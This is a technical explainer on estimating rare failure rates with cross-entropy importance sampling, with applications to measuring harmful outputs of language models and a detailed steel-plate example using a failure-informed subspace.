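# Estimating rare harmful outputs with cross-entropy importance sampling in a low-dimensional subspace

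## How importance sampling and the cross-entropy method estimate a rare failure rate

Importance sampling estimates the probability of an event that ordinary testing would almost never produce. It draws samples from an altered distribution under which the event is common, then weights each sample so that the average estimates the event's probability under the original distribution. The cross-entropy method is used to choose the altered distribution. Engineers use the two together to estimate how often a structure will fail, and AI researchers have applied them to self-driving cars and language models. Choosing the altered distribution is difficult when the inputs have hundreds of dimensions, so dimension reduction is used to limit the choice to the few directions that most affect whether a failure occurs.

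Estimating rare failure rates matters in AI because people query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). At one million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query produces one harmful output a day on average, but a test of a thousand queries would almost certainly show none.

### The cost of plain sampling

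Any such estimate refers to a nominal distribution, the distribution whose failure rate the tester wants to know. Let f(x) be its probability density, or simply its probability where x is something discrete such as a text. Let I(x) equal 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the average of I under f:

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx

Engineers usually define failure with a limit-state function, a graded score that is zero or negative exactly when the system fails. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2020) writes this function as the system's largest permitted response minus its actual response. It gives 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁰ as the typical range of p in such problems.

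Plain sampling, also known as crude or naive Monte Carlo, draws N independent samples from f and reports the fraction that fail. Each sample is a coin flip with variance p(1 − p), so the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/N. Its coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is

CV = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

Np is the expected number of failures in the sample, so precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. A CV of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p samples. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn calculate in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that a CV of 1% at p = 10⁻⁶ requires 10¹⁰ samples.

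With a smaller budget, the most likely result is no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) notes that a sample mean of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Zero failures in N samples does set an upper limit of about 3/N on the true rate, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures would be only about 5%. OpenAI's alignment blog applies this arithmetic to a test on roughly 100,000 public chatbot conversations. One observed event corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, but the true rate must be near 0.003% for a 95% chance of observing at least one. An estimate based on one event has a coefficient of variation of about 100%.

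### Which rate: prompts, answers or traffic

A language model's "failure rate" can mean three different things, because both the prompt and the model's answer can vary by chance. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so the prompt alone determines the answer.

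Wu and Hilton study how often a model's next token is a particular target when the prompt is drawn at random from a specified distribution. They run the model at temperature 0, so its output is deterministic and all the randomness comes from the prompt.

Angell and colleagues instead fix one prompt and let the answer vary. They define query risk as the probability that a judge, which can be a person or a model, rates a sampled answer to that prompt as harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the same number the elicitation probability. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also fix the input and estimate how often random sampling from the model produces a rare event.

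The rate over all deployment traffic averages query risk over the prompts that users actually send. Both sources of chance contribute to it.

These numbers can differ greatly. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 has a query risk of 1% and every other prompt has none. The deployment rate is then one in a million. The deterministic rate may well be zero, because a model that refuses the risky prompt 99 times in 100 will probably also refuse it at temperature 0. Angell and colleagues measured a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When the model always chose the most probable token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

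Jones and colleagues define three further summaries for a batch of n queries, which take different values in the same invented case. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability in the batch, here 1% for any batch big enough to contain a risky prompt. Behavior frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Here it is one in 10,000 for a threshold of 0.5% and zero for a threshold of 5%. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one query in the batch produces the behavior, about 63% for a million queries. These values differ by several orders of magnitude, so a reported failure rate is ambiguous unless the developer says which summary it is.

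Plain sampling can estimate the deployment rate when failures are not too rare. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer, has a candidate model write a new one, and counts the undesired answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tested this on four models with roughly 1.3 million conversations. Even if all of those had gone to one model, the 100/p rule implies that only rates above about 8 in 100,000 could be estimated with a 10% CV. But the method needs no altered distribution, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) stresses that developers can check its forecast against real traffic after release.

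### Reweighting samples from another distribution

Importance sampling replaces f with a proposal distribution q, which engineers call the biasing density. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the integral unchanged:

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is the average, under q, of I(x) times the importance weight w(x) = f(x)/q(x). So the tester draws x₁, …, x_N from q and computes

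p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

A failure that q produces ten times as often as f counts for a tenth. The expected value of p̂ is exactly p if q can produce every failure that f can produce. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) states the condition this way. Angell and colleagues require q to cover every output of the nominal model, including harmless ones. That is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since a harmless sample adds zero to the sum. If q cannot produce some of the failures, p̂ converges to the probability of the others, and the data contain no sign of the shortfall.

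The tester must also be able to compute w. This is straightforward for answers from a model whose token probabilities are available, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. It is harder for deployment prompts, because the developer has a log of past conversations but no formula for f. This is one reason simple resampling suits this case.

The variance of the estimate is

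Var(p̂) = (1/N) [∫ I(x) w(x)² q(x) dx − p²]

Because w²q equals wf, the integral is p times W, where W is the average weight of a failure drawn from the nominal distribution. Dividing by p² gives

CV² = (1/N) (W/p − 1)

In plain sampling every weight is 1, so W = 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. A good proposal brings W down towards p, but W is never smaller than p divided by the hit rate, which is the share of the proposal's samples that fail. A proposal whose samples rarely fail is therefore always poor. Even with a high hit rate, a proposal can still be poor if it gives some failures too little probability, because those failures then get very large weights.

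The ideal proposal is the nominal distribution conditioned on failure:

q⋆(x) = I(x) f(x)/p

Every sample from q⋆ is a failure with weight p, so the estimator has zero variance and a single draw gives p exactly. But the formula for q⋆ contains p, the quantity being estimated, so in practice we approximate q⋆ with a simpler distribution.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a failure is any x > 4. Then the failure rate p is about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, and plain sampling needs about 3.2 million draws for a CV of 10%.

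Now take as proposal a Gaussian with the same variance centred at 4. Half of its draws fail. The weight works out to w(x) = exp(8 − 4x), which is 0.00034 at the boundary and shrinks beyond it. Completing the square in the variance integral gives

pW = e¹⁶ × P(x > 8) ≈ (8.89 × 10⁶) × (6.22 × 10⁻¹⁶) ≈ 5.53 × 10⁻⁹

That is 5.51 times p², so N × CV² = 4.51. A CV of 10% takes about 450 draws, about 7,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

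Suppose failure in the example instead means x above 4 or below −4, which doubles the true probability to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The proposal centred at 4 can produce any number, so the support condition still holds and the estimator remains unbiased. But a draw below −4 has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ under this proposal, and it would carry a weight of at least e²⁴, roughly 26 billion. Any realistic run will therefore miss that side and give an estimate of about half the true rate. The CV that the tester computes from the 450 draws will still be near 10%, because none of those draws fall below −4. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage and regard it as the central difficulty in designing proposals for language models, where a harmful event can occur in many different wordings.

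### The cross-entropy method

On a line anyone can see that the proposal belongs near 4. In general the tester has to search for it. The cross-entropy method narrows the search to a proposal family q(x; v), a set of distributions indexed by a few parameters v, such as all Gaussians with their means and covariances. It then selects the member closest to the ideal proposal q⋆ in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities under the first of them:

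KL = ∫ q⋆(x) ln q⋆(x) dx − ∫ q⋆(x) ln q(x; v) dx

The parameters v appear only in the last integral, so minimising the divergence means maximising that integral. Substituting q⋆ = I f/p and dropping the constant 1/p removes the unknown probability from the problem:

maximise over v: ∫ I(x) f(x) ln q(x; v) dx

The tester can estimate this integral from samples of any convenient distribution r, again by reweighting:

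maximise over v: Σ I(xᵢ) [f(xᵢ)/r(xᵢ)] ln q(xᵢ; v)

This is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, except that it uses only the failures and counts each in proportion to its weight. For a Gaussian family, the new mean is the weighted average of the failing samples, and the new covariance is their weighted covariance. De Boer and colleagues obtain similar closed formulas for the wider class of natural exponential families. Minimising the variance of p̂ directly would be closer to the tester's aim, but it generally requires numerical optimisation. The main argument for using KL divergence is the convenience of the closed formulas.

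A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small variance. In the notation above, N × CV² is always at least e^KL − 1, and it can be far larger. In the Gaussian example, if the fit can move the mean but must keep the variance at 1, the fitted mean is 4.23, the average of x among failures, and the estimate again needs about 450 draws. If the fit can also change the variance, the fitted standard deviation is only 0.22, because nearly all failures lie just above 4. The variance of p̂ is then infinite, even though about 85% of draws fail, compared with the earlier 50%. This happens because the narrow Gaussian's density falls off so much faster than the nominal density that the weights grow without limit. A draw at 5.5 would have a weight of about 2, more than 60,000 times p, but such a draw is so unlikely that a typical run would look excellent. The usual protection is a defensive mixture, which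 draws a fixed share of complete samples from the nominal distribution. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

The first fit requires failures, but samples from the nominal distribution contain almost none. The standard algorithm therefore approaches the failure region through a series of easier targets. It assumes a score S(x) that rises towards failure, with failure defined as S(x) ≥ γ. One suitable score is the negative of a limit-state function, with γ = 0.

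1. Set v to the parameters of the nominal distribution.
2. Draw N samples from the current proposal, score them, and set a temporary threshold at the score that only the top fraction ρ of the samples reach. A typical ρ lies between 0.01 and 0.1. If the temporary threshold passes γ, use γ instead.
3. Keep the samples at or above the threshold, known as the elite samples, and fit v to them by weighted maximum likelihood. The weights compare the nominal distribution with the proposal that produced the samples.
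4. Return to step 2 until the threshold equals γ.
5. Draw a new and usually larger sample from the final proposal and compute p̂.

With ρ = 0.1 and the variance fixed at 1, the Gaussian example takes three rounds. Apart from sampling noise, the thresholds are 1.28, 3.04 and 4, and the fitted means are 1.75, 3.32 and 4.23.

Drawing a new sample in step 5 keeps the estimate unbiased because the proposal is already fixed when those draws are made. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (Miller, Corcoran and Schneider, 2021) gives a more compact version of the algorithm that computes p̂ from the last adaptation round. This version needs fewer samples, but it uses the same draws to compute the estimate and to decide when to stop.

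Reuven Rubinstein of the Technion in Haifa developed the cross-entropy method. In 1997 he published an adaptive, variance-minimising algorithm for rare events in random networks. The cross-entropy version followed in 1999 and turned out to solve optimisation problems as well. The optimisation variant leaves out the importance weights because it only has to find a high-scoring point, not estimate a probability under a nominal distribution.

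De Boer and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a network of five links with random lengths, where failure means that the shortest route from one end to the other is at least 2. They used 1,000 samples per round and reached the target in five rounds. A final sample of 100,000 gave p = 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with an estimated CV of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million draws for the same precision and gave 1.30 × 10⁻⁵, so the two estimates agree within their errors. Plain sampling took about 6,350 seconds, and the cross-entropy method took 3. The fitted parameters indicate that failure in this network depends strongly on some links and very little on others. The mean length of one link rose from 0.25 to 1.69, while that of another rose only from 0.10 to 0.13.

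Critics of the standard algorithm mostly object that it wastes samples. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, note that each round discards everything except the elite samples; a later version of the method smooths the cut-off so that all samples contribute. Tong and Stadler (2022), in *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions*, add that the final estimate typically ignores every sample used for fitting, which wastes a lot of computation when each one requires a long simulation. The covariance update can also fail. Miller and colleagues found that the fitted Gaussian may have zero variance in some direction, in which case they keep the previous round's covariance.

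A poor fit wastes samples, and it can also produce a wrong estimate whose error bar may not reveal the problem. Kroese and colleagues tested the standard algorithm on the probability of at least 48 heads in 80 flips of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, which is exactly computable and about 8.10 × 10⁻²⁸. After five rounds of 10,000 samples, a typical estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated CV of 30%, so the true value was more than five estimated standard errors away. They also fitted the parameters to samples taken approximately from q⋆ itself. A Markov chain, a random walk designed to settle into a given distribution, can produce such samples without knowing p. This fit used a fifth as many samples and led to an estimate of 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated CV of 1%. The estimator was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how well the parameters were fitted. Kroese and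 colleagues say that more samples per round would also have improved the standard algorithm considerably.

### Why the method needs a graded score

The intermediate thresholds work only if S(x) can rank samples that do not fail. Suppose S(x) is only the verdict, 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. In the first round, far fewer than a fraction ρ of the samples fail, so the threshold is 0. Every sample then counts as elite, and the fit returns the nominal distribution with a little noise, so the next round starts where the first one did. Skipping the thresholds and fitting to failures directly does not help either, because with no failures in the sample, every term of the weighted sum is zero and all values of v fit equally well.

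Physical systems usually have a suitable score, such as the distance between a load and its limit, and so does simulated driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), an early application of the cross-entropy method to an AI system, defines failure as a safety score at or below a threshold. It approaches that threshold through quantiles, usually with the quantile level ρ between 0.01 and 0.2.

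Language models often lack such a score. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues a combination of commands which deletes important data. The agent either deletes the data or doesn't, so a useful score would have to measure how close a harmless run came to deleting it. The perfect score would be the probability of eventual failure given the text so far. Computing it means summing over all possible continuations, and GPT-2 Small, an early model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of just ten tokens. Before the first token, this score equals the failure rate p, so computing it would already give the quantity to be estimated. Training a second model to predict the score runs into the same shortage of examples, since ordinary sampling yields one failure per 1/p runs on average.

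A coarse score can stall the algorithm too. The judge that Angell and colleagues use for harmful requests grades answers on five levels from 0 to 1. If more than 90% of a model's answers are plain refusals graded 0, the top-tenth threshold is again 0. Angell and colleagues avoid raising the threshold over several rounds by starting with versions of the model steered towards harm. They steer the model by shifting its internal activations along a chosen direction, and the steered versions produce enough harmful answers to fit the proposal in a single round. Yang and colleagues keep the yes-or-no definition of failure and guide the search with a separate differentiable signal, which needs no observed failures.

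## A steel plate with 869 random inputs: how the failure-informed subspace works

Engineers usually have the graded score that language models lack, and they can often differentiate it. Uribe and colleagues use the score and its gradient in a method that fits the proposal along only a few directions, however many inputs there are. Their largest test is a steel plate with 869 random inputs and a failure probability of about 3.6 in a million.

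### The plate

The plate is a square, 0.32 m on each side and 0.01 m thick, with a hole of radius 0.02 m in the middle. Its left edge is fixed, and a random load acts on its right edge, Gaussian with a mean of 60 MPa and a standard deviation of 12 MPa.

The stiffness of the steel (its Young's modulus) also varies randomly from place to place, with a mean of 200,000 MPa and a standard deviation of 30,000 MPa. Nearby points have similar stiffness, but the correlation between the log stiffness at two points falls to about 0.37 when they are 0.04 m apart. To turn this random field into a list of numbers, Uribe and colleagues approximate its logarithm with a Karhunen–Loève expansion, which is a sum of fixed spatial patterns, each multiplied by its own standard Gaussian variable. They keep the 868 patterns that account for the most variance in the field, 92.5% in total. The 868 Gaussian variables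 and the load, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, form an input x of 869 independent standard Gaussian variables.

The plate fails when the principal stress σ(x) at a point on the rim of the hole exceeds 320 MPa, the yield strength of the steel. The limit-state function is therefore

g(x) = 320 − σ(x)

Each evaluation of g requires a numerical solution of the elasticity equations on a mesh of 282 elements.

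A Gaussian proposal over all 869 inputs has 378,884 free parameters, nearly all of them in the covariance matrix. The cross-entropy method would have to fit these from a few hundred or a few thousand simulations per round, and such fits break down in high dimension even when the failure boundary is flat. But the stress at one point probably depends on fewer than 869 separate quantities, because it is proportional to the load and averages out much of the fine variation in stiffness. Uribe and colleagues expect this kind of smoothing in many physical systems, so that the response varies mainly along a few combinations of the inputs. They call the space spanned by those combinations the failure-informed subspace.

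### Treating failure as a likelihood

The method for finding the subspace comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over unknown parameters and multiplies it by a likelihood, which measures how well each parameter value explains the data. Dividing the product by a normalising constant, called the evidence, gives the posterior distribution.

The ideal proposal q⋆ = I f/p has the same form as a Bayesian posterior, with the nominal density f as the prior, the failure indicator I as the likelihood, and the failure probability p as the evidence. No data are involved, so q⋆ is not a posterior in the usual sense, but the same mathematics applies. Bayesian statisticians already had a way to find the directions along which a posterior differs most from its prior. Zahm, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Certified dimension reduction in nonlinear Bayesian inverse problems*,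 gave a version with an error bound, and Uribe and colleagues adapt it to failure probabilities.

That method needs the gradient of the log-likelihood, which the failure indicator does not have. Its logarithm is 0 for every failure and minus infinity for every safe input, with a jump at the boundary. Uribe and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth curve:

Iₛ(x) = ½ [1 + tanh(−g(x)/s)]

The smoothing parameter s sets the width of the transition. The smoothed indicator is ½ on the boundary, where g = 0. It is about 0.88 at g = −s, just inside the failure region, and about 0.12 at g = s. As s shrinks towards zero, Iₛ approaches the original indicator. Uribe and colleagues also tried the cumulative Gaussian curve, but it gave noisier estimates in a simpler benchmark when they drew only 100 samples per round.

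The smoothing parameter s also replaces the moving threshold of the standard algorithm. It starts at infinity, where every input has the same smoothed indicator, and decreases each round. Every sample contributes to each fit, with weight Iₛ(x) f(x)/q(x). The algorithm chooses each new s so that these weights have a coefficient of variation of 1.5, which makes N weighted samples roughly as informative as 0.31N equally weighted ones. This choice keeps successive targets close enough for the current samples to be useful.

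### The matrix H

Let qₛ be the smoothed failure distribution, proportional to Iₛ(x) f(x). The matrix H is the average, under qₛ, of the outer product of the log-indicator's gradient with itself:

H = ∫ [∇ ln Iₛ(x)] [∇ ln Iₛ(x)]ᵀ qₛ(x) dx

For any unit vector u, uᵀHu is the mean squared slope of ln Iₛ along u. The eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction along which the log-indicator changes most steeply on average. If an eigenvalue is zero, moving along its eigenvector does not affect failure.

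The chain rule expresses this gradient in terms of the gradient of the limit-state function:

∇ ln Iₛ = −(∇g/s) [1 + tanh(g/s)]

The factor in brackets is 1 on the boundary and falls to 0 deep inside the failure region. On the safe side it rises to 2, but qₛ gives little probability to inputs well short of failure. H therefore depends mostly on how the stress changes near the boundary.

A benchmark with a curved boundary shows how a problem with many inputs can have a small subspace. Uribe and colleagues take d standard Gaussian inputs and the limit-state function

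g(x) = 4 + (κ/4)(x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d

The function's gradient is always a combination of two fixed vectors, one with equal entries and one pointing along x₁ − x₂, so H has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, even with 1,000 inputs. The algorithm found rank 2 in every round. With 1,000 samples per round, it estimated failure probabilities of 6.61 × 10⁻⁶ for κ = 5 and 4.74 × 10⁻⁶ for κ = 10. The exact values are 6.62 × 10⁻⁶ and 4.73 × 10⁻⁶.

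### Fitting the proposal along the kept directions

Suppose the algorithm keeps the r leading eigenvectors of H. Let y be the r coordinates of x along them and z the other d − r coordinates. A rotation of independent standard Gaussian variables gives independent standard Gaussian variables again, so the nominal density splits into f(y) f(z). The proposal replaces only the first factor:

q(x; v) = q(y; v) f(z)

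Here q(y; v) is a Gaussian with a free mean and covariance. With r = 4 it has 14 parameters, compared with 378,884 for the full space. The importance weight is

w(x) = f(y) f(z) / [q(y; v) f(z)] = f(y)/q(y; v)

The proposal alters only four coordinates, so the other 865 cancel exactly in the importance weight and add nothing to its variation. If the proposal altered all 869 slightly, the weight would be a product of 869 ratios and could vary enormously from sample to sample.

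The discarded coordinates z still affect whether the plate fails. For each sample, the algorithm draws z from its nominal distribution, combines it with the kept coordinates y into a complete input, and computes the resulting stress. A poor choice of directions therefore makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. If the algorithm kept no directions, it would reduce to plain sampling.

One round of the algorithm goes as follows:

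1. Draw N complete inputs from the current proposal, which is the nominal distribution in the first round, and compute the stress for each.
2. Compute the ratio I/Iₛ for each sample. If its coefficient of variation is at most 1.5, stop and estimate p from these samples using the original indicator I. This condition can hold only if at least 31% of the samples fail.
3. Otherwise, reduce s as described above.
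4. Compute the gradient of the stress for each sample, estimate H as a weighted average, and find its eigenvectors.
5. Keep the smallest number of eigenvectors for which half the sum of the discarded eigenvalues is at most 0.01.
6. Fit the mean and covariance of y by weighted maximum likelihood, and return to step 1.

The kept directions change from round to round because H does. After the last round, an optional refinement draws more samples from the final proposal, 50 at a time, until the estimated CV of p̂ falls to about 0.05. These samples need no gradients because the proposal no longer changes.

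### The error bound

The rule in step 5 comes from an upper bound on a KL divergence. The bound compares two distributions. One is the smoothed failure distribution

qₛ(x) = Iₛ(x) f(x)/pₛ

where pₛ is the average of Iₛ under f. The other is its best reduced approximation

q̄(x) = a(y) f(x)/pₛ

where a(y) is the average of Iₛ over the discarded coordinates, with y held fixed. Among all distributions that change f only through y, this one has the smallest KL divergence from qₛ.

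The proof starts from the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which Gross published in 1975. It limits how unevenly a function can be spread over a Gaussian distribution in terms of the function's slope. For a smooth function h of standard Gaussian variables z, it states that

∫ h² ln(h² / E[h²]) f(z) dz ≤ 2 ∫ ‖∇h‖² f(z) dz

Now let h depend on y as well. For each fixed y, the discarded coordinates z are still standard Gaussian, so the inequality holds with E[h²] replaced by the average for that y. Averaging both sides over y gives the subspace logarithmic Sobolev inequality:

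∫ h² ln(h² / E[h² | y]) f(x) dx ≤ 2 ∫ ‖∇_z h‖² f(x) dx

The slope on the right now includes only the discarded directions.

Next, set h² = Iₛ/pₛ. Then h² f is qₛ, and E[h² | y] is a(y)/pₛ. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore Iₛ/a(y), which equals qₛ/q̄, so the left-hand side is exactly KL(qₛ‖q̄). On the right, ∇h = ½ h ∇ ln Iₛ. Squaring this gives a factor of ¼, and the inequality becomes

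KL(qₛ‖q̄) ≤ ½ ∫ ‖∇_z ln Iₛ‖² qₛ(x) dx

The integral is the mean squared slope of ln Iₛ over the discarded directions. When those directions are eigenvectors of H, it equals the sum of their eigenvalues:

KL(qₛ‖q̄) ≤ ½ (λᵣ₊₁ + … + λ_d)

Keeping the leading eigenvectors minimises the right-hand side for a given r, but not necessarily the divergence itself. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that the optimal projection is generally hard to find in nonlinear problems, whereas minimising the bound requires only the eigenvectors of one matrix. Zahm and colleagues prove the inequality for a wider class of nominal distributions than Gaussians, but this doesn't settle whether it holds for text.

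Zahm and colleagues checked how tight the bound is in an example where the exact divergence is known. Suppose the likelihood reduces the variance of a discarded coordinate from 1 to 1/(1 + α). The bound for that coordinate is ½ α²/(1 + α), and the true divergence is ½ [ln(1 + α) − α/(1 + α)]. At α = 0.2 these are 0.017 and 0.008, so the bound is about twice the true value. At α = 10 they are 4.5 and 0.74. The bound is therefore fairly tight for directions that matter little, which are the ones the algorithm is meant to discard.

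Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp detection of low-dimensional structure in probability measures*, add a lower bound on the divergence, equal to half the squared length of the mean of z under qₛ. If the mean of the failures along a discarded direction is 0.2 standard deviations from zero, the divergence is at least 0.02, twice the tolerance. A tester can estimate this mean from the weighted samples without gradients. However, a mean of zero does not show that a direction is unimportant. In the curved benchmark, x₁ − x₂ has a mean of zero among failures by symmetry, but for κ = 5 its variance falls to less than a twentieth of the nominal value.

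### What a tolerance of 0.01 means

Uribe and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.01 in all their experiments. Suppose the eigenvalues were 40, 3, 0.5, 0.012 and 0.004, followed by zeros. If we kept two directions, the dropped eigenvalues would sum to 0.516, and half of that is 0.258, which is above the tolerance. If we kept three, they would sum to 0.016, and half of that is 0.008, which is below it, so the rank would be 3.

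A divergence of 0.01 is easiest to interpret for the original indicator. Let π(y) be the probability of failure given the kept coordinates y. The divergence from q⋆ to its best reduced approximation is the average of ln(1/π(y)) over all failures. If that average is at most 0.01, no more than 1.4% of failures can have π(y) below ½, so in nearly all failures the kept coordinates alone imply at least a 50% chance of failure.

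The bound does not guarantee this directly, because it applies to the smoothed distribution. It grows without limit as s goes to zero, even when the true divergence stays finite. For a flat boundary four standard deviations from the origin, with g measured in standard deviations, the leading eigenvalue is approximately 4.23/s when s is small, so halving s doubles it. The same scaling applies to any direction that has a small effect on the boundary, so a fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the smoothed indicator sharpens.

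The bound also leaves out the error of the fitted Gaussian. For any proposal q that keeps z nominal, Zahm and colleagues show that the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(qₛ‖q) = KL(qₛ‖q̄) + KL(q̄‖q)

The bound limits only KL(qₛ‖q̄), the loss from discarding directions. The remaining term measures how poorly the Gaussian fits within the subspace, and it can be large even when no directions are discarded. In the one-dimensional example with failure above 4, the bound is zero because there are no directions to discard, but the Gaussian with fitted mean and variance still gives an estimate with infinite variance. The estimate for the plate probably has infinite variance too, because its proposal is a fitted Gaussian with no defensive mixture and the load has no upper limit.

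The algorithm also has to estimate H from samples. Zahm and colleagues show that the estimated eigenvalues still give a valid bound after a modest upward correction, provided there are enough independent samples from the target distribution and the gradients have tails no heavier than Gaussian. Without the correction, the estimated bound tends to be too low, because the algorithm uses the same samples to choose the directions and to measure what remains outside them. The proof requires a sample size at least proportional to the rank of H, which could be as high as 869, but in practice Zahm and colleagues find that a multiple of the kept rank r is enough. Uribe and colleagues quote a rule of thumb of 2 to 10 times r ln(d), which is 54 to 271 samples for r = 4 and d = 869.

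### Results for the plate

Uribe and colleagues ran the algorithm 40 times at each of three sample sizes. They compared it with 100 runs of subset simulation, which they describe as the standard efficient method for high-dimensional reliability problems. Subset simulation writes a small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities and estimates each with Markov chains. The table gives averages per run.

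| Method | Samples per round | Stress evaluations | Gradients | Estimate of p | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-informed subspace | 100 | 2,396 | 675 | 3.57 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.050 |
| Failure-informed subspace | 250 | 2,416 | 1,612 | 3.60 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.046 |
| Failure-informed subspace | 500 | 3,685 | 3,037 | 3.62 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.043 |
| Subset simulation | 3,000 | 16,200 | none | 3.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.215 |

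The CVs are near 0.05 mostly because the refinement stops once it reaches that value, so the number of stress evaluations needed to get there is more informative. Plain sampling would need about 110 million evaluations for a CV of 0.05, and subset simulation about 300,000, assuming that its variance falls in proportion to the number of runs averaged.

With 100 samples per round, the refinement used about 1,700 of the 2,396 evaluations. The final estimate therefore used about 1,800 samples, including the 100 from the last round. At the same efficiency, a CV of 10% would take about 450 samples, the same number as in the one-dimensional example with a proposal centred at 4. Once the algorithm has found the subspace, an estimate with 869 inputs therefore needs about as many samples as an estimate with one.

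No exact answer is available for the plate, so subset simulation is the main check on accuracy. Its average has a standard error of about 2%. The subspace estimates are 3.5% to 4.8% lower, which is about one and a half to two standard errors. The gap could be due to chance, but a proposal that gives the estimator infinite variance would also tend to produce slightly low estimates. In the one-dimensional example, 1,800 draws from the fitted Gaussian would rarely go beyond 4.9, where about 1% of the failures lie. The comparison rules out a large missed failure region, but the subspace estimates could still be off by a few percent.

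The average final rank was 3 with 100 samples per round and 4 with 250 or 500. The highest rank in any run was 8 with 100 samples, 9 with 250 and 12 with 500. Uribe and colleagues observed that the rank tended to rise over the rounds. They suggest that this happens because the stress becomes more nonlinear as the samples approach the failure region, so its gradient points in more directions. The decrease in s probably contributes too, because it raises all the non-zero eigenvalues while the tolerance stays at 0.01. The average final s was 0.098 with 100 samples per round and 0.051 with 500, so the runs with more samples also had a sharper indicator. The published results do not separate the effect of the nonlinearity from that of the smaller s.

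### Why truncating the inputs is different

A simpler way to reduce the dimension would be to keep only the first 25 or 100 stiffness patterns and set the others to zero. Uribe and colleagues tested this by running subset simulation with 25, 100, 500 and 868 patterns. The estimated failure probability changed with the number of patterns, because each truncation removes some of the random variation in stiffness. The estimate is then for a smoother plate, and drawing more samples cannot correct the difference.

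The failure-informed subspace method reduces only the proposal to three or four dimensions, so all 869 inputs still vary in every simulation. Truncating the input distribution itself would be very different. Zahm and colleagues point out that a truncated distribution has no probability outside its own subspace, so the KL divergence from the full distribution to it is infinite.

Truncating the Karhunen–Loève expansion also selects directions by how much of the variance over the whole plate they account for, whereas H ranks them by their effect on failure. A pattern that accounts for little of that variance may still affect the stress at the rim of the hole, and a dominant pattern may hardly affect it. However, computing H requires gradients of the stress, while the Karhunen–Loève patterns depend only on the nominal distribution.

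Even the full calculation with 868 patterns omits 7.5% of the variance of the log stiffness. The estimate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ therefore applies to a truncated model of the plate, and the reported CV does not include error from the omitted variation.

### The cost of gradients

The savings depend on computing gradients efficiently. Uribe and colleagues use the adjoint method, which finds the derivatives of the stress with respect to all 869 inputs by solving one additional system of equations. Without it, a tester could change each input slightly and recompute the stress, but this would take 869 extra evaluations per gradient. The 675 gradients in the setting that uses the least computation would then take about 587,000 evaluations, nearly twice what subset simulation would need for the same precision. On these figures, the method uses less computation than subset simulation as long as one gradient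 takes less computation than about 440 stress evaluations.

When gradients are expensive, Uribe and colleagues recommend few samples per round and more refinement. They also suggest using separate sample sizes for stress evaluations and gradients. *Certified Dimension Reduction for Bayesian Updating with the Cross-Entropy Method* develops this idea for Bayesian problems and gives heuristic rules for choosing both sample sizes in each round.

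The failure-informed subspace requires gradients, and some limit-state functions have no usable gradient. El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2020) raise this objection in *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* and propose a simpler choice of direction. They fit the full mean vector but adjust the variance only along the line from the origin to that mean, which takes d + 1 parameters and no extra simulations. They argue that, with Gaussian inputs and a single failure region, failures cluster just beyond the boundary, so the variance in that direction shrinks. They acknowledge that this direction is not always the best. In one of their examples, as in the curved benchmark above, the variance changes most along a different axis, although their method still outperformed the standard cross-entropy method in high dimension.

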